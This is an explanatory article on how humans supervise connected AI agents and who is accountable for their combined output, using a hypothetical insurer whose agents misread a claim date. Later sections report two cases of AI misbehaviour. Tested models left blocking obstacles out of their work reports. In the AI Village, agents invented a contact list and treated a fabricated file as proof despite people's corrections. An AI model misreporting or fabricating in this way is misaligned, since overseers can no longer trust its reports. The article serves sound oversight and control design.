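# Human supervisors of several connected AI systems and accountability for what the systems do together

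## What supervising several connected AI systems means

Supervising connected AI systems means overseeing two or more automated systems that pass work to one another, and treating them as a whole. Organisations have long put people in charge of single programs, but connected programs build on each other's output, so a result may come from several of them. The supervisor has to know what the systems produce together, step in when something goes wrong and explain afterwards what happened.

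Many of these systems are AI agents, which are software built on an AI model, usually a large language model. An agent plans steps towards a goal, acts through tools such as a database or an email account, observes the result and repeats. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this loop to distinguish agents from software that answers one prompt and stops. Systems are connected when at least one uses the output of another. A handoff is the point where one system passes data, instructions or a task to another, and a combined output is a result that two or more connected systems produced together.

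### An insurer with three agents

A hypothetical insurer illustrates these terms. Its intake agent extracts data from a claim form, its assessment agent uses the data to accept or refuse the claim, and its letter agent informs the customer. The process has two handoffs, and the letter is a combined output.

Suppose a household insurance policy runs out on 30 June. A pipe bursts on 24 June and the customer files a claim on 3 July. The intake agent puts 3 July, the filing date, into a field labelled "claim date". The assessment agent reads the field as the date of the loss, finds that cover ended three days earlier and refuses the claim. The letter agent tells the customer that the policy had lapsed. The claim was valid, and the insurer will keep refusing every claim for a loss within the policy's term that the customer files after the term ends.

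Each agent passes its own tests. The intake team confirms that the extracted dates match the forms. The assessment team confirms that its agent makes correct decisions when given dates of loss. The letter team confirms that the letters state the decision faithfully. But nobody has tested whether the intake and assessment agents use "claim date" for the same date.

Reid and colleagues, who wrote their study for the Australian government, recommend that agents exchange fixed, named fields instead of free text. In their example, a claims-triage agent passes a record with a field called "incident_date" to a claims-assessment agent. That label makes misreading less likely, but an automatic format check would still accept 3 July in that field because it is a valid date, even though it is the wrong one.

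The insurer is somewhat ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose, outside software development. Firms that did run agents in stages often passed the whole original context along, which leaves little to misunderstand. One real parallel is PwC Singapore, a professional services firm that drafts parts of its internal reports with three coordinated agents working mainly in sequence. Human specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it.

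### Three arrangements

The PwC case comes from the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Singapore launched the framework in January, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework describes three simple ways to connect agents.

In a sequential arrangement, such as the insurer's process, agents work one after another, and each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. In another arrangement, one agent directs the others, calling on specialised agents as needed. IMDA calls the directing agent a "supervisor", but "orchestrator" is less likely to be confused with the human supervisor. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand off work to one another when needed.

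How the agents are connected changes what a human supervisor has to watch. Ten agents in sequence have nine handoffs, all known in advance. An orchestrator with nine specialists has eighteen, nine out and nine back, but all of them go through the orchestrator. Ten agents that may each pass work to any other have ninety possible handoffs, and the supervisor can learn which ones occurred only by checking the records.

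How the agents are arranged also affects how far errors spread. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations while holding tools, prompts and computing budgets constant. Agents that worked separately and had their results pooled amplified errors 17.2 times. Central coordination reduced this to 4.4 times because the orchestrator could catch mistakes before combining the results. Whether central coordination improved performance depended on the task. It did 80.8% better than a single agent on a financial reasoning task, but every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on step-by-step planning.

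### Cause, accountability and liability

When the customer with the burst pipe complains, "who is responsible?" can mean several things.

It can be a question about which system, step or handoff caused the outcome. Here, a filing date became a date of loss in the handoff between intake and assessment. Identifying this cause does not assign blame. Sometimes no single system, step or handoff is the cause, because the harm arose from many individually reasonable actions, a pattern known as diffuse causation.

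Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear consequences for it. The insurer's head of claims has to tell the board why the company refused valid claims, and may lose a bonus over it, despite having written none of the software. Liability is accountability enforced by law, as when a court orders the insurer to pay for the ruined kitchen.

An organisation can know exactly what caused a failure and still have nobody who must answer for it. It can also be liable when no employee did anything wrong. IMDA says that a company that deploys agents remains accountable for what they do, as do the people assigned to oversee them, even before the cause of a failure is known. The duty can hardly rest with the agents because, as Reid and colleagues point out, dismissal and liability do not deter them.

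### Before, during and after an action

A supervisor can exercise control through approval, monitoring and audit. With approval, the system stops before an action until a person consents. Monitoring takes place while the system runs, with alerts that can halt the work. In an audit, someone examines the records afterwards. IMDA recommends all three, with approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale.

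Suppose a system misreads the date a customer's pipe burst, and a claims handler must approve every refusal. IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear, without long logs or raw data. Such a request would read "loss 3 July, cover ended 30 June, refuse", and even a careful handler would approve it. Approval helps only if the handler also sees the customer's own account of when the pipe burst.

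Monitoring needs a baseline. An alert for a sudden rise in refusals over lapsed cover would catch the fault if a software update introduced it, but not if it had been there since launch, because the inflated rate would look normal. An audit that compares refused claims with the original forms would find the error, but only after the letters had gone out.

Organisations therefore mix the three according to what is at stake. Dayos, an automation company whose practice IMDA describes, sorts its internal IT requests by how serious an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review is realistic. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%. A refused insurance claim would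 be hard to place on this scale, because the insurer can in principle reverse the refusal, but a customer who believes the letter may never ask for that.

### Why the whole needs its own supervisor

Three competent teams, each accountable for one agent, would not have caught the problem with the date. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents".

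Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proved a version of this claim. The proof treats a system as a set of capabilities plus rules of the form "whoever has all of these can also reach that". Suppose one agent has capability *u*₁, another has *u*₂, and a rule says that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together yield a forbidden result *f*. Neither agent can reach *f* alone, so each passes a safety check, but together they can reach it. In the insurer's case, *u*₁ might be access to customers' medical records and *u*₂ the power to post letters to any address. This minimal counterexample shows that checking the parts cannot guarantee the safety of the whole, but it doesn't show how often the whole will fail. However, Spera found rules that need several capabilities at once in 42.6% of 900 recorded tool-using runs from public benchmarks.

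*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows, traces many failures to coordination between agents, such as when one agent hands over a task before its preconditions are met or omits an identifier the next agent needs. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) examines the technical standards through which agents and tools communicate. It finds that a standard can pass its own checks and still fail when its output becomes another standard's trusted input. The most security-critical logic is often in the software that connects the two standards, which usually falls outside the security scope of both. The paper calls these connecting components "unowned responsibility points".

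The system as a whole needs a supervisor because someone has to be responsible for what happens between the agents. If one team already runs all three of the insurer's agents, its head can do this, provided that the job includes the combined output and the meaning of what passes at each handoff. IMDA likewise advises organisations to test agents both individually and together.

Looking only at final results is not enough either. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated office tasks in which an earlier stage had spotted a missing approval. When the handoff note left the matter for someone else to settle later, the requirement stopped being binding in 76.7% of cases, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. In a separate test, an instruction to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, yet 95.3% of the handoff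 notes remained defective. A supervisor who saw only the outcomes would have thought the process nearly sound. At the insurer, an agent could similarly shorten "do not decide before the plumber's report arrives" to "plumber's report pending" in its handoff note, and the harm might not be visible until another agent decided a claim without the report.

### How errors add up

Good individual scores can also hide a higher error rate for the whole system, because each agent adds its own errors. Suppose each of the insurer's three agents is right 98% of the time, no agent corrects an earlier mistake, and errors are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake on a claim doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. Then about 94.1% of results are correct (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98), and at 1,000 claims a day, about 59 are wrong.

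Independence is a convenient assumption and usually a false one. The count moves when it fails:

| How the errors fall | Wrong results per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| All three agents fail on the same claims | 20 |
| Errors are independent | 59 |
| No two agents ever fail on the same claim | 60 |
| Errors are independent, but the misread date also spoils 30 claims | 87 |

Running all three agents on the same AI model pushes the results towards the top row, because the agents may make mistakes on the same badly written forms. Fewer claims then go wrong in total, but agreement between agents is no longer much evidence that they are right. This matters as soon as the insurer adds another agent as a checker.

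Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two models wrongly accept false statements at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false statements that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If one system errs 10% of the time and another 5%, both err together 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent and 5% of the time, ten times as often, when their errors overlap completely. At a correlation of 0.25, the average measured between models' text answers, both err together about 2.1% of the time, four times what an insurer assuming independence would expect.

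Buying the checker from another supplier gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues found, in readings of models' internal activity, that pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading that activity, shared errors rose slightly. Adding more models to vote on the answer does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote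 of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, while the best single model reached 90.5%.

Errors that pass from one agent to the next break independence differently. The assessment agent scored 98% on tests with correct input, and those tests don't measure its accuracy when the date is wrong. If 30 of the day's 1,000 claims resemble the burst pipe, the agent gets essentially all 30 wrong, and the total rises from 59 to about 87 even though no agent's test score changes.

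A passed-on error also becomes harder to recognise. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 false figures in the output of the first of four agents that together wrote financial reports. A false cost figure became a growth rate, then a sentence about "cost headwinds", then part of an approved report. A language model acting as auditor, without access to the source documents, spotted 72.0% of the false figures at the first stage and 50.9% at the last. In a separate run without checks, 60.7% survived to the end. A single check at the end left 58.4%, partly because it could not correct anything, whereas checks at every handoff left 16.2%. The study used older models and the rates will differ elsewhere, but the advantage of checking early does not depend on a particular model, because a figure can still be matched directly to its source at the first handoff.

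The same kind of check would still have missed the insurer's error. Singh and Pawar's checks compared numbers with reference data. A check that compared the intake agent's date with the claim form would find 3 July in both and accept it. To catch the error, someone has to know which date the assessment agent needs.

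## How the supervisor differs from the operator, the administrator and the owner

"Operator" can mean a person, a company or even a piece of software, depending on who uses the word, so saying that the operator of the assessment agent should know which date it needs doesn't make clear who should know.

In engineering, an operator is the person at the controls, such as someone who drives a crane or watches the gauges in a power station. In transport law, the operator is usually the company that runs the service, such as the airline rather than the pilot. AI developers may use the word for a business that builds on their model. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, defines operators as companies and individuals that access Claude through its programming interface, typically to build products. Anthropic notes that these operators often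 aren't following conversations in real time, but they take on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms when they accept its usage policies.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls the operator the "developer", meaning a customer of the company's programming interface, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to that definition in the August 2026 revision. Both companies use these roles mainly to settle whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict. If an insurer is the customer, the insurer itself is the operator or developer, not anyone in its claims department.

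Software can be an operator too. Anthropic defines operators and users by their role in the conversation, so a copy of Claude that directs other copies acts as their operator or user. It should treat whatever they send back as information, not as instructions. If the insurer used such an orchestrator and the intake agent reported at the handoff "do not decide before the plumber's report arrives", the orchestrator would not have to obey unless someone had written that rule into its own instructions. Eloquent AI's *Agent Deployment Manager*, a job advertisement from a company that supplies banks and insurers, uses "Operators" as a name for AI systems that do the customer's work.

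So someone who says after a wrong refusal that "the operator should have caught it" could mean an employee, the insurer, an orchestrator or the agent that made the mistake. The engineering sense, a person who runs one system from day to day, is the most useful for dividing work inside an organisation. At the insurer, the intake agent's operator deals with unreadable scans and restarts failed jobs. The supervisor is responsible for what the three agents produce together, including refusal letters that the intake operator never sees.

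### Owners, sponsors and managers in Microsoft's system

"Owner" is just as ambiguous. It can mean the system's administrator, who controls its settings, credentials and permissions, or its sponsor, who answers within the organisation for its purpose and continued use.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a service that gives AI agents identities with which they sign in to other systems, separates the two jobs but calls the administrator the "owner". Microsoft expects owners to be developers or IT professionals. Sponsors are usually product managers, team leads or other business staff who know what the agent is for and can decide whether to keep it. An agent can also have a "manager", the person to whom it reports in the organisation's hierarchy. Their powers differ considerably:

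| | Owner | Sponsor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Settings, credentials, owners and sponsors | Sponsors only | Nothing |
| Stop | Can disable an agent and re-enable it | Can disable an agent but not re-enable it | No |
| Delete | Can delete an agent, restore it or erase it permanently | Can delete an agent, but not permanently, and cannot restore it | No |
| Request | Access for the agent | Access for the agent | Access for the agent's user account |
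| Compulsory | No | Yes, when someone creates an agent | No |

Microsoft's documentation used to contradict itself on whether a sponsor could re-enable an agent. Microsoft wrote that owners can do this "unlike sponsors", but on the same page listed "enabling and disabling agents" among the sponsor's powers. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a record of the edit, shows that Microsoft resolved this on 4 September 2026 by removing "enabling" and adding that a sponsor who disables or deletes something by mistake should ask an owner or administrator to recover it. *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) records the same correction to Microsoft's instructions for end users that day.

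The rule works like the emergency stop on a production line, which any worker may press but only a qualified person may reset. A sponsor who sees a run of bad refusals can halt the assessment agent without technical knowledge, but someone who understands its configuration has to restart it. Connected agents complicate this, because stopping one affects the others. The intake agent would keep adding claims to a queue that no agent was processing, and customers would hear nothing. The sponsor couldn't restart the assessment agent alone. Owners are optional, so if the agent had none, the sponsor would have to find an administrator with rights over the organisation's agents in general.

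The manager's title sounds the most like a supervisor's, but the manager has the least power. If the insurer listed someone as manager of all three agents, that person could see them in the administration software and request access for their user accounts, but could not stop any of them.

Requiring a sponsor ensures that a name is on file, but not that the named person is paying attention. If someone creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, the service normally makes that person the sponsor. A group can also be a sponsor, which gives every member the sponsor's powers, and one agent can have up to 100 sponsors. With that many sponsors, each can easily assume that another is checking.

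Microsoft has added tools to keep the record current. One can automatically transfer sponsorship when a sponsor changes jobs or leaves, which Microsoft says prevents "orphaned agents". *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to the documentation, also describes trial policies that require a minimum number of sponsors or periodic reconfirmation. Another trial policy warns owners when an agent has been inactive for 60 days, disables it after 90 and deletes it after 455. These tools would help the insurer find an abandoned agent, but they would not flag the assessment agent, which works every day and has a sponsor.

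The larger limitation is that the roles belong to individual agents. In Microsoft's list for software developers, agent identities and the templates for creating them have owners and sponsors, while agents' user accounts have sponsors and managers. The list doesn't include workflows that join several agents, so the insurer could complete every field for all three agents without recording who is accountable for the claims process.

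The insurer could partly solve this by naming one person as sponsor of all three agents. That person could then stop any of them. But Microsoft describes a sponsor's duties in terms of each agent's purpose, access and continued use, so the insurer would still have to make someone responsible for the meaning of "claim date".

### Dividing duties across an organisation

Singapore's framework divides the work by team instead of by agent. IMDA offers this division as an illustration, since organisations differ. Decision makers, such as board members and department heads, set the goals, choose the permitted uses, limit the agents' access to data and decide how staff escalate problems. Product teams design, build, test and monitor the agents and teach people to use them. Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and regularly attack the systems to find weaknesses. Users attend training, follow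 the usage policies and report faults.

In this scheme, the product team is mostly responsible for the combined output because it does the testing and monitoring. This works when one team builds the whole process, but the insurer has three teams, and each can do everything on IMDA's list for its own agent. IMDA also warns that a change to one agent can cascade through connected workflows, and advises organisations to define which changes require a review. Redefining a date field should require one, but the intake team may see it as a small correction to its own agent.

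PwC Singapore comes closer to supervising the whole, because it divides duties for its report-drafting system as one application and not for each of the three agents separately. A "use case owner" confirms that the system serves a legitimate business need, remains accountable for its responsible use and ensures suitable human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, including access rights and data sources. PwC's AI Factory, the team that developed the system, maintains the prompts, models, tools and safeguards, and handles model changes through a standard procedure instead of leaving them to users. Specialists review the drafts for accuracy and completeness.

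PwC uses "owner" in nearly the opposite sense to Microsoft. PwC's use case owner is responsible for the system's purpose and oversight, while a technical team controls the settings. A company that used both definitions could easily have two people called the owner of the same system, each expecting the other to deal with a faulty result.

PwC's arrangement has two advantages over the insurer's. One team builds all three agents, so the same people know what each agent sends and what input the next one needs. The specialists also see the combined output before it has any effect, and they have the expertise to judge it. But the use case owner's listed duties do not include checking what passes between the agents. PwC leaves that to the builders' monitoring and the specialists' review, which is reasonable for an internal draft that a professional will rewrite. These checks would be a weaker safeguard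 for a refusal letter that goes straight to a customer.

### What "agent managers" and "agent bosses" do

Employers have started to create jobs for people who look after AI agents, but the job titles don't reliably describe the work. "Agent boss" is the broadest title. Jared Spataro, a marketing executive at Microsoft, defined it in 2025 as someone who "builds, delegates to and manages agents", according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*. He expected every worker to need to think this way. An agent boss directs agents to extend the boss's own work, so a claims department could have fifty agent bosses and still have nobody who follows a claim from the initial form to the final letter.

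*To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers* (Srinivasan and Wei, 2026) describes a role closer to the supervisor's. The agent manager is a leader responsible for how agents learn, collaborate, perform and work safely alongside people. Srinivasan and Wei draw on examples from Salesforce, which sells AI agents, and other large organisations. They compare the role to that of the product managers who emerged with the software industry.

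Job advertisements give "agent manager" a more technical meaning. Marcura's *AI Agent Manager, Operations* describes a post in Dubai for someone who will identify, design, build and deploy agents for document processing and similar work. Marcura calls it an "individual contributor role", the usual term for a job without staff to manage. TurnKey Staffing's *AI Agent Manager, Operations and Efficiency for Carnegie* likewise describes a person who builds, configures and maintains agents and writes their prompts. The post in Virtual Vocations' *AI Agent Manager* (2026) is closer to an administrator's, because the manager audits agents, sets standards for testing and maintaining them, and administers a customer-support department's software.

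Jobs with "operations" in the title can come closer to supervision. Virtual Vocations' *Senior Manager, AI Operations* (2026) advertises a post responsible for the health of a company's major voice and text workflows after launch. The manager has to know the status and failure modes of every major workflow, lead the response when one deteriorates and see the investigation through. Because the job covers whole workflows and their business results, the manager has a reason to look at what several agents produced together.

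MediaMint wants its Head of Agentic AI Operations to organise real-time monitoring, on-call staff and reviews after incidents. Its advertisement includes measures such as agents' success rates, failure modes and cost per run. The insurer's agents could do well on all of these while refusing valid claims, since each agent completes its task. Ema, which calls its products "AI Employees", is advertising for someone to look after their day-to-day performance, set error thresholds and write procedures for escalating problems. Much of that is an operator's work across many systems.

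A job with a less formal title can cover more of the supervisor's concerns. In *Agent Wrangler*, Gumbo advertises for a contractor to help decide where agents may act alone, where they need human review and where the company should not use them at all. The contractor also documents handoffs and fallback procedures, but would partly be checking their own work because they design and run the workflows too.

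A company with an agent manager may simply have hired someone to build agents, though these few advertisements can't show how common each kind of job is. Employees are often unsure whom to approach in any case. ITPro cites a 2025 survey by Asana, a maker of work-management software, in which a third of 2,025 office workers in the United States and Britain did not know whom to contact about an AI problem. It also cites a Wharton report from the same year, which found that a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI.

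### The unassigned handoff

Suppose the insurer does better than those companies and gives each of its three agents an operator, an administrator and a sponsor. After the customer with the burst pipe complains, each of them investigates:

| Role | Responsibility | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the intake agent | Running that agent from day to day | The date in the record matches the form |
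| Administrator of the assessment agent | Its settings, credentials and permissions | The agent has the right access and an approved configuration |
| Sponsor of the assessment agent | Its purpose and continued use | The agent decides claims, as intended, and the insurer still needs it |
| Supervisor of the claims process | The combined output and the handoffs | The assessment agent treats a filing date as the date of loss |

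If the insurer has no supervisor, the investigation produces three correct findings but doesn't explain the refusal. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a similar problem in its guidance on running agents. When teams track technical and business measures separately, the agents' owners can't explain what a coordination failure has cost the business. AWS recommends handoff procedures that include escalation to a person, so someone has to fill that role.

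Once the fault is found, someone still has to decide who should fix it. The intake administrator could put the date of loss into the "claim date" field, or the assessment administrator could make the agent look for the date of loss elsewhere in the record. Each can reasonably think the other's agent needs changing, and neither has authority over both agents.

A fix that looks right to one team may also cause a new error. Suppose the letter agent also reads "claim date" and correctly uses it to tell customers when the insurer received their claim. If the intake team starts putting the date of loss in that field, the refusals stop, but the letters now give the wrong date of receipt, which could mislead a customer whose deadline runs from it. The person who chooses the fix needs to know every agent that reads the field, and no single agent's administrator has a reason to keep track of them all.

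### When an existing process owner is enough

Many organisations already have a process owner, someone accountable for a business process from start to finish, whichever teams carry out the steps. At the insurer, this is the head of claims. One could object that the head of claims was always responsible for wrongful refusals, whether people or software made them, and that a separate supervisor would only add another person everyone else assumes is checking.

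The objection is sound when the process owner is also responsible for the agents in practice. The head of claims would need to understand what passes at each handoff, be told of changes to any agent before they take effect, and be able to trace a claim and stop the process. A head of claims who meets these conditions is the supervisor, so the insurer needs no new post. PwC's use case owner is in a similar position, with one technical team to call on and specialists who review every draft.

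McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* offers some support for combining the roles. McKinsey separates accountability for using an agent's output from accountability for building and tuning the workflow, but expects the two to merge once agents lead the work. It also advises companies to have at least one person in every business area oversee the deployment of these workflows, but doesn't compare companies that followed this advice with companies that didn't.

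The objection is weaker when the process owner has inherited a process that people used to carry out. A human assessor who saw 3 July in the date field and a June pipe burst in the customer's description would probably have asked a colleague which date was right. The head of claims depended on that habit, perhaps without knowing it. Nobody had written it into the procedure, so it was left out of the agents' instructions. The process owner has the same formal responsibility as before but no longer has that check.

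It also fails when the process owner lacks authority over part of the process. If the letter agent belongs to the communications department and also writes to motor and travel customers, the head of claims can't change it alone. If an outside supplier provides the assessment agent, the head of claims may not learn that the supplier has changed it. IMDA advises organisations to make each party's obligations clear in the contract, to ask for logs of the agent's actions, and to restrict what the agent does where a supplier can't provide such features. The head of claims would have to take part in that negotiation, which companies often leave to their purchasing and IT departments.

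The insurer can find out whether anyone supervises the handoffs between its agents by asking the head of claims which date the assessment agent uses, which other agents read the same field, and who would warn the claims department before either changed. If the head of claims has to send these questions to three different teams, no one supervises the handoffs yet, even though the process has an owner.

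## The supervisor's duties and the powers they require

If the insurer makes its head of claims the supervisor of all three agents, it has settled who is accountable. But the head of claims can do the job only with the right information and enough authority. The work begins before launch and continues after something has gone wrong, and each duty has its own requirements:

| Duty | Information it needs | Power it needs |
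|---|---|---|
| Approve the purpose and limits | What the agents can access and do, separately and together | To refuse or postpone the launch |
| Specify the handoffs | What each field means to every agent that fills or reads it | To block a change to any of the agents |
| Set approval points | Which actions are serious or hard to undo | To make the system wait for a person |
| Watch combined results | Finished claims, the original documents and complaints | To obtain records from every team and supplier |
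| Intervene | What is running, what is waiting and what has already taken effect | To pause, stop, restrict or reverse the agents' work |
| Escalate | Who can decide what the supervisor can't | To keep the process stopped until that person replies |
| Review incidents | Every affected claim and every recent change | To order repairs and decide when to restart |

Most of these powers reach across teams, so the insurer has to grant them explicitly.

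### Setting limits and defining handoffs

The supervisor first approves what the whole system is for and what it may not do. The purpose of the insurer's system might be to decide household claims of up to £5,000. IMDA advises organisations to give agents only the tools and data they need, and to plan how to take them offline. It also prefers software-enforced limits to instructions in a prompt. An assessment agent told not to approve more than £5,000 may still do so, but a payment system that rejects larger sums will block the payment.

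IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, controls its payroll agent in this way. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential that specifies which employee records it can use, which expenses it can accept and how much it can transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. A similar limit on total payments would protect the insurer from overpaying, but it wouldn't protect customers from wrongful refusals, which cost the insurer nothing at first. The supervisor would need a separate limit on refusals, such as a daily number above which the agents stop and wait for a person.

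The supervisor and the three teams then agree on what passes at each handoff. Reid and colleagues give the example of a travel-booking agent that receives a free-text request with no departure airport or cabin class. The agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. When the same request arrives as a form with those two fields empty, the agent stops and asks for the missing details.

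The insurer could likewise replace "claim date" with two fields, "date of loss" and "date received", and define both. If a form gives no date of loss, the intake agent leaves the field empty and the assessment agent has to ask for it. The letter agent can still tell customers when their claims arrived. The intake agent might still extract the wrong date, so someone has to compare a sample of its records with the customers' accounts.

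These definitions are useful only as long as every team follows them. IMDA suggests a light review for small changes to prompts, a full review for a new model or greater autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for critical changes to high-stakes decisions. A team may underestimate the importance of a change to its own agent, so the supervisor should choose the level of review, and no team should go ahead with a change until the supervisor has chosen.

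### Deciding what needs approval

IMDA counts sending a communication as irreversible, along with making a payment and permanently deleting data. By that standard a refusal letter needs a person's approval, even though the insurer could later reverse the refusal.

IMDA considers a yes or no sufficient to approve a simple request, such as access to a database, but a complicated plan may need editing, and a high-risk action can require a written reason. The insurer could use the written reason to check the handoff by requiring claims handlers to enter the date of loss from the customer's description before they approve a refusal. For the burst pipe, the handler would enter 24 June, and the software could flag the conflict with 3 July.

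An early check can prevent later mistakes. At Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, agents draft memos on where customers' wealth came from. According to IMDA, people review the agents' work after the assessment of the income and financial documents, and again before anyone relies on the memo. A check straight after intake would let the insurer correct a date before a decision depended on it.

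Standing permissions also need limits. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, needs new permission each session before it can edit files. Users can permanently allow a command within a project, but it requires approval again if a later command looks suspicious. If the claims supervisor lets the agents refuse some claims without review, that permission should end whenever someone changes one of the agents.

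When nobody is available to approve an action, or an agent attempts something that no policy covers, IMDA advises blocking the action. The insurer would therefore hold the letter without refusing the claim. A customer with a flooded kitchen may then have to wait all weekend, so the supervisor needs deputies.

### Watching the combined results

Reid and colleagues recommend checking the final output against the original task, as well as checking each agent's part. The claims supervisor would take a sample of finished claims and, for each one, read the customer's account, the policy and the letter together. Anyone who did this for the burst pipe claim would see the mistake without knowing how the software works.

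Refusal totals help if the supervisor can compare them with those from when people assessed the claims. If the mix of claims has stayed much the same, the comparison would expose even a fault that has existed since launch.

Complaints are another source of information. IMDA advises organisations to give people a human contact through whom they can dispute decisions. Customer service staff may settle these complaints one at a time without noticing a pattern, so the supervisor should see them grouped by reason. If five customers in a week say their loss happened before the policy ended, the supervisor would know to check the date field.

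The supervisor also decides in advance what each alert should trigger. IMDA suggests that minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may require halting the agents until a person has investigated.

### Why the agents' own reports are not enough

An agent's account of its work may leave out a problem that the supervisor needs to know about. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports tests of whether two new models behave as intended. The models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of these tests, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section called "Blocker Deception".

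The models' actions improved while their reports of obstacles got worse, so a supervisor can't treat good performance as evidence of complete reporting. Two tests can't show how often these omissions happen in ordinary work. OpenAI substantially reduced them in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. An insurer that built its own software on the model would have to write and test such instructions itself.

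At the insurer, the assessment agent might fail to open the plumber's report, decide the claim without it and record only "assessed under policy terms". Neither the letter agent nor a supervisor who read only the agents' summaries would see any sign that the report had been left out. The document store's access log would show that the assessment agent never opened the report, and it is better evidence than the summaries because the agent doesn't write it.

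The text a model produces while working through a problem has a similar weakness. IMDA and Reid et al. both warn that it may not faithfully explain why an agent acted, although Reid et al. still consider it one of the best tools available for understanding an agent's decision.

Agreement between agents doesn't make their reports reliable either. Reid and colleagues describe an incident from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, when asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching, although people repeatedly told them the list didn't exist. The search ended only when a person stepped in.

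### Stopping connected agents

Supervisors can intervene without shutting everything down. Reid and colleagues say human reviewers need authority to stop one agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools, undo actions that have not yet taken effect or switch to manual work. A pause suits a suspected fault because the agents can resume if the suspicion proves wrong.

Stopping a system is harder when its agents can start other agents. Suppose the insurer replaces its fixed sequence with an orchestrator that starts a sub-agent for each claim, and the supervisor shuts down the orchestrator while 40 sub-agents are working. The orchestrator stops assigning claims, but the 40 sub-agents may keep deciding claims and sending letters with nothing directing them.

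Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which stopping the orchestrator also sends a stop signal to its sub-agents and any agents they have started. They also recommend time limits, after which an agent shuts down automatically, and caps on the number of running sub-agents and the resources they can use.

The time limits and caps matter most if the orchestrator crashes before it sends the signal. If at most *N* sub-agents are running, each sends no more than *r* letters a minute and each stops within *T* minutes, the number of letters sent after the crash is at most

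*N* × *r* × *T*.

If 40 sub-agents can each send one letter a minute and have ten minutes left to run, they could send up to 400 letters. With an hour left, they could send up to 2,400. These figures assume that sub-agents can't extend their own time or start replacements. The supervisor can set the limits according to how many wrong letters the insurer could realistically correct.

Revoking access to the mail system would stop the letters without the agents' cooperation, as long as the mail system checks permission for every letter. If it checks only at the start of a task, the sub-agents can finish any they have started. Reid and colleagues therefore say that revoking a permission must interrupt work in progress.

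None of this undoes completed actions. Reid and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints during long tasks so that staff can return the agents to the last state known to be good. This rollback can restore the insurer's records, but it can't recall a letter that a customer has read. If it erases the list of letters sent, the letter agent may even send them again. The insurer should keep that list out of the rollback and preserve the evidence of the failure before restoring anything.

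A delay makes more actions reversible. If the insurer holds refusal letters until the next morning, a supervisor who discovers the fault at four in the afternoon can cancel that day's letters. Customers then hear a day later, which is a reasonable delay for avoiding wrongful refusals, but the insurer needn't apply it to emergency payments. If letters have already gone out, the insurer has to write again, reopen the claims and pay what it owes.

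Claims also keep arriving after a shutdown. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do critical work by hand once agents have taken it over. A supervisor with no trained assessors to take over may hesitate to stop the agents, even with clear authority. Before launch, the insurer should rehearse shutting down all the agents, check whether any are still running, and have people process a day's claims manually.

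### Escalation and incident review

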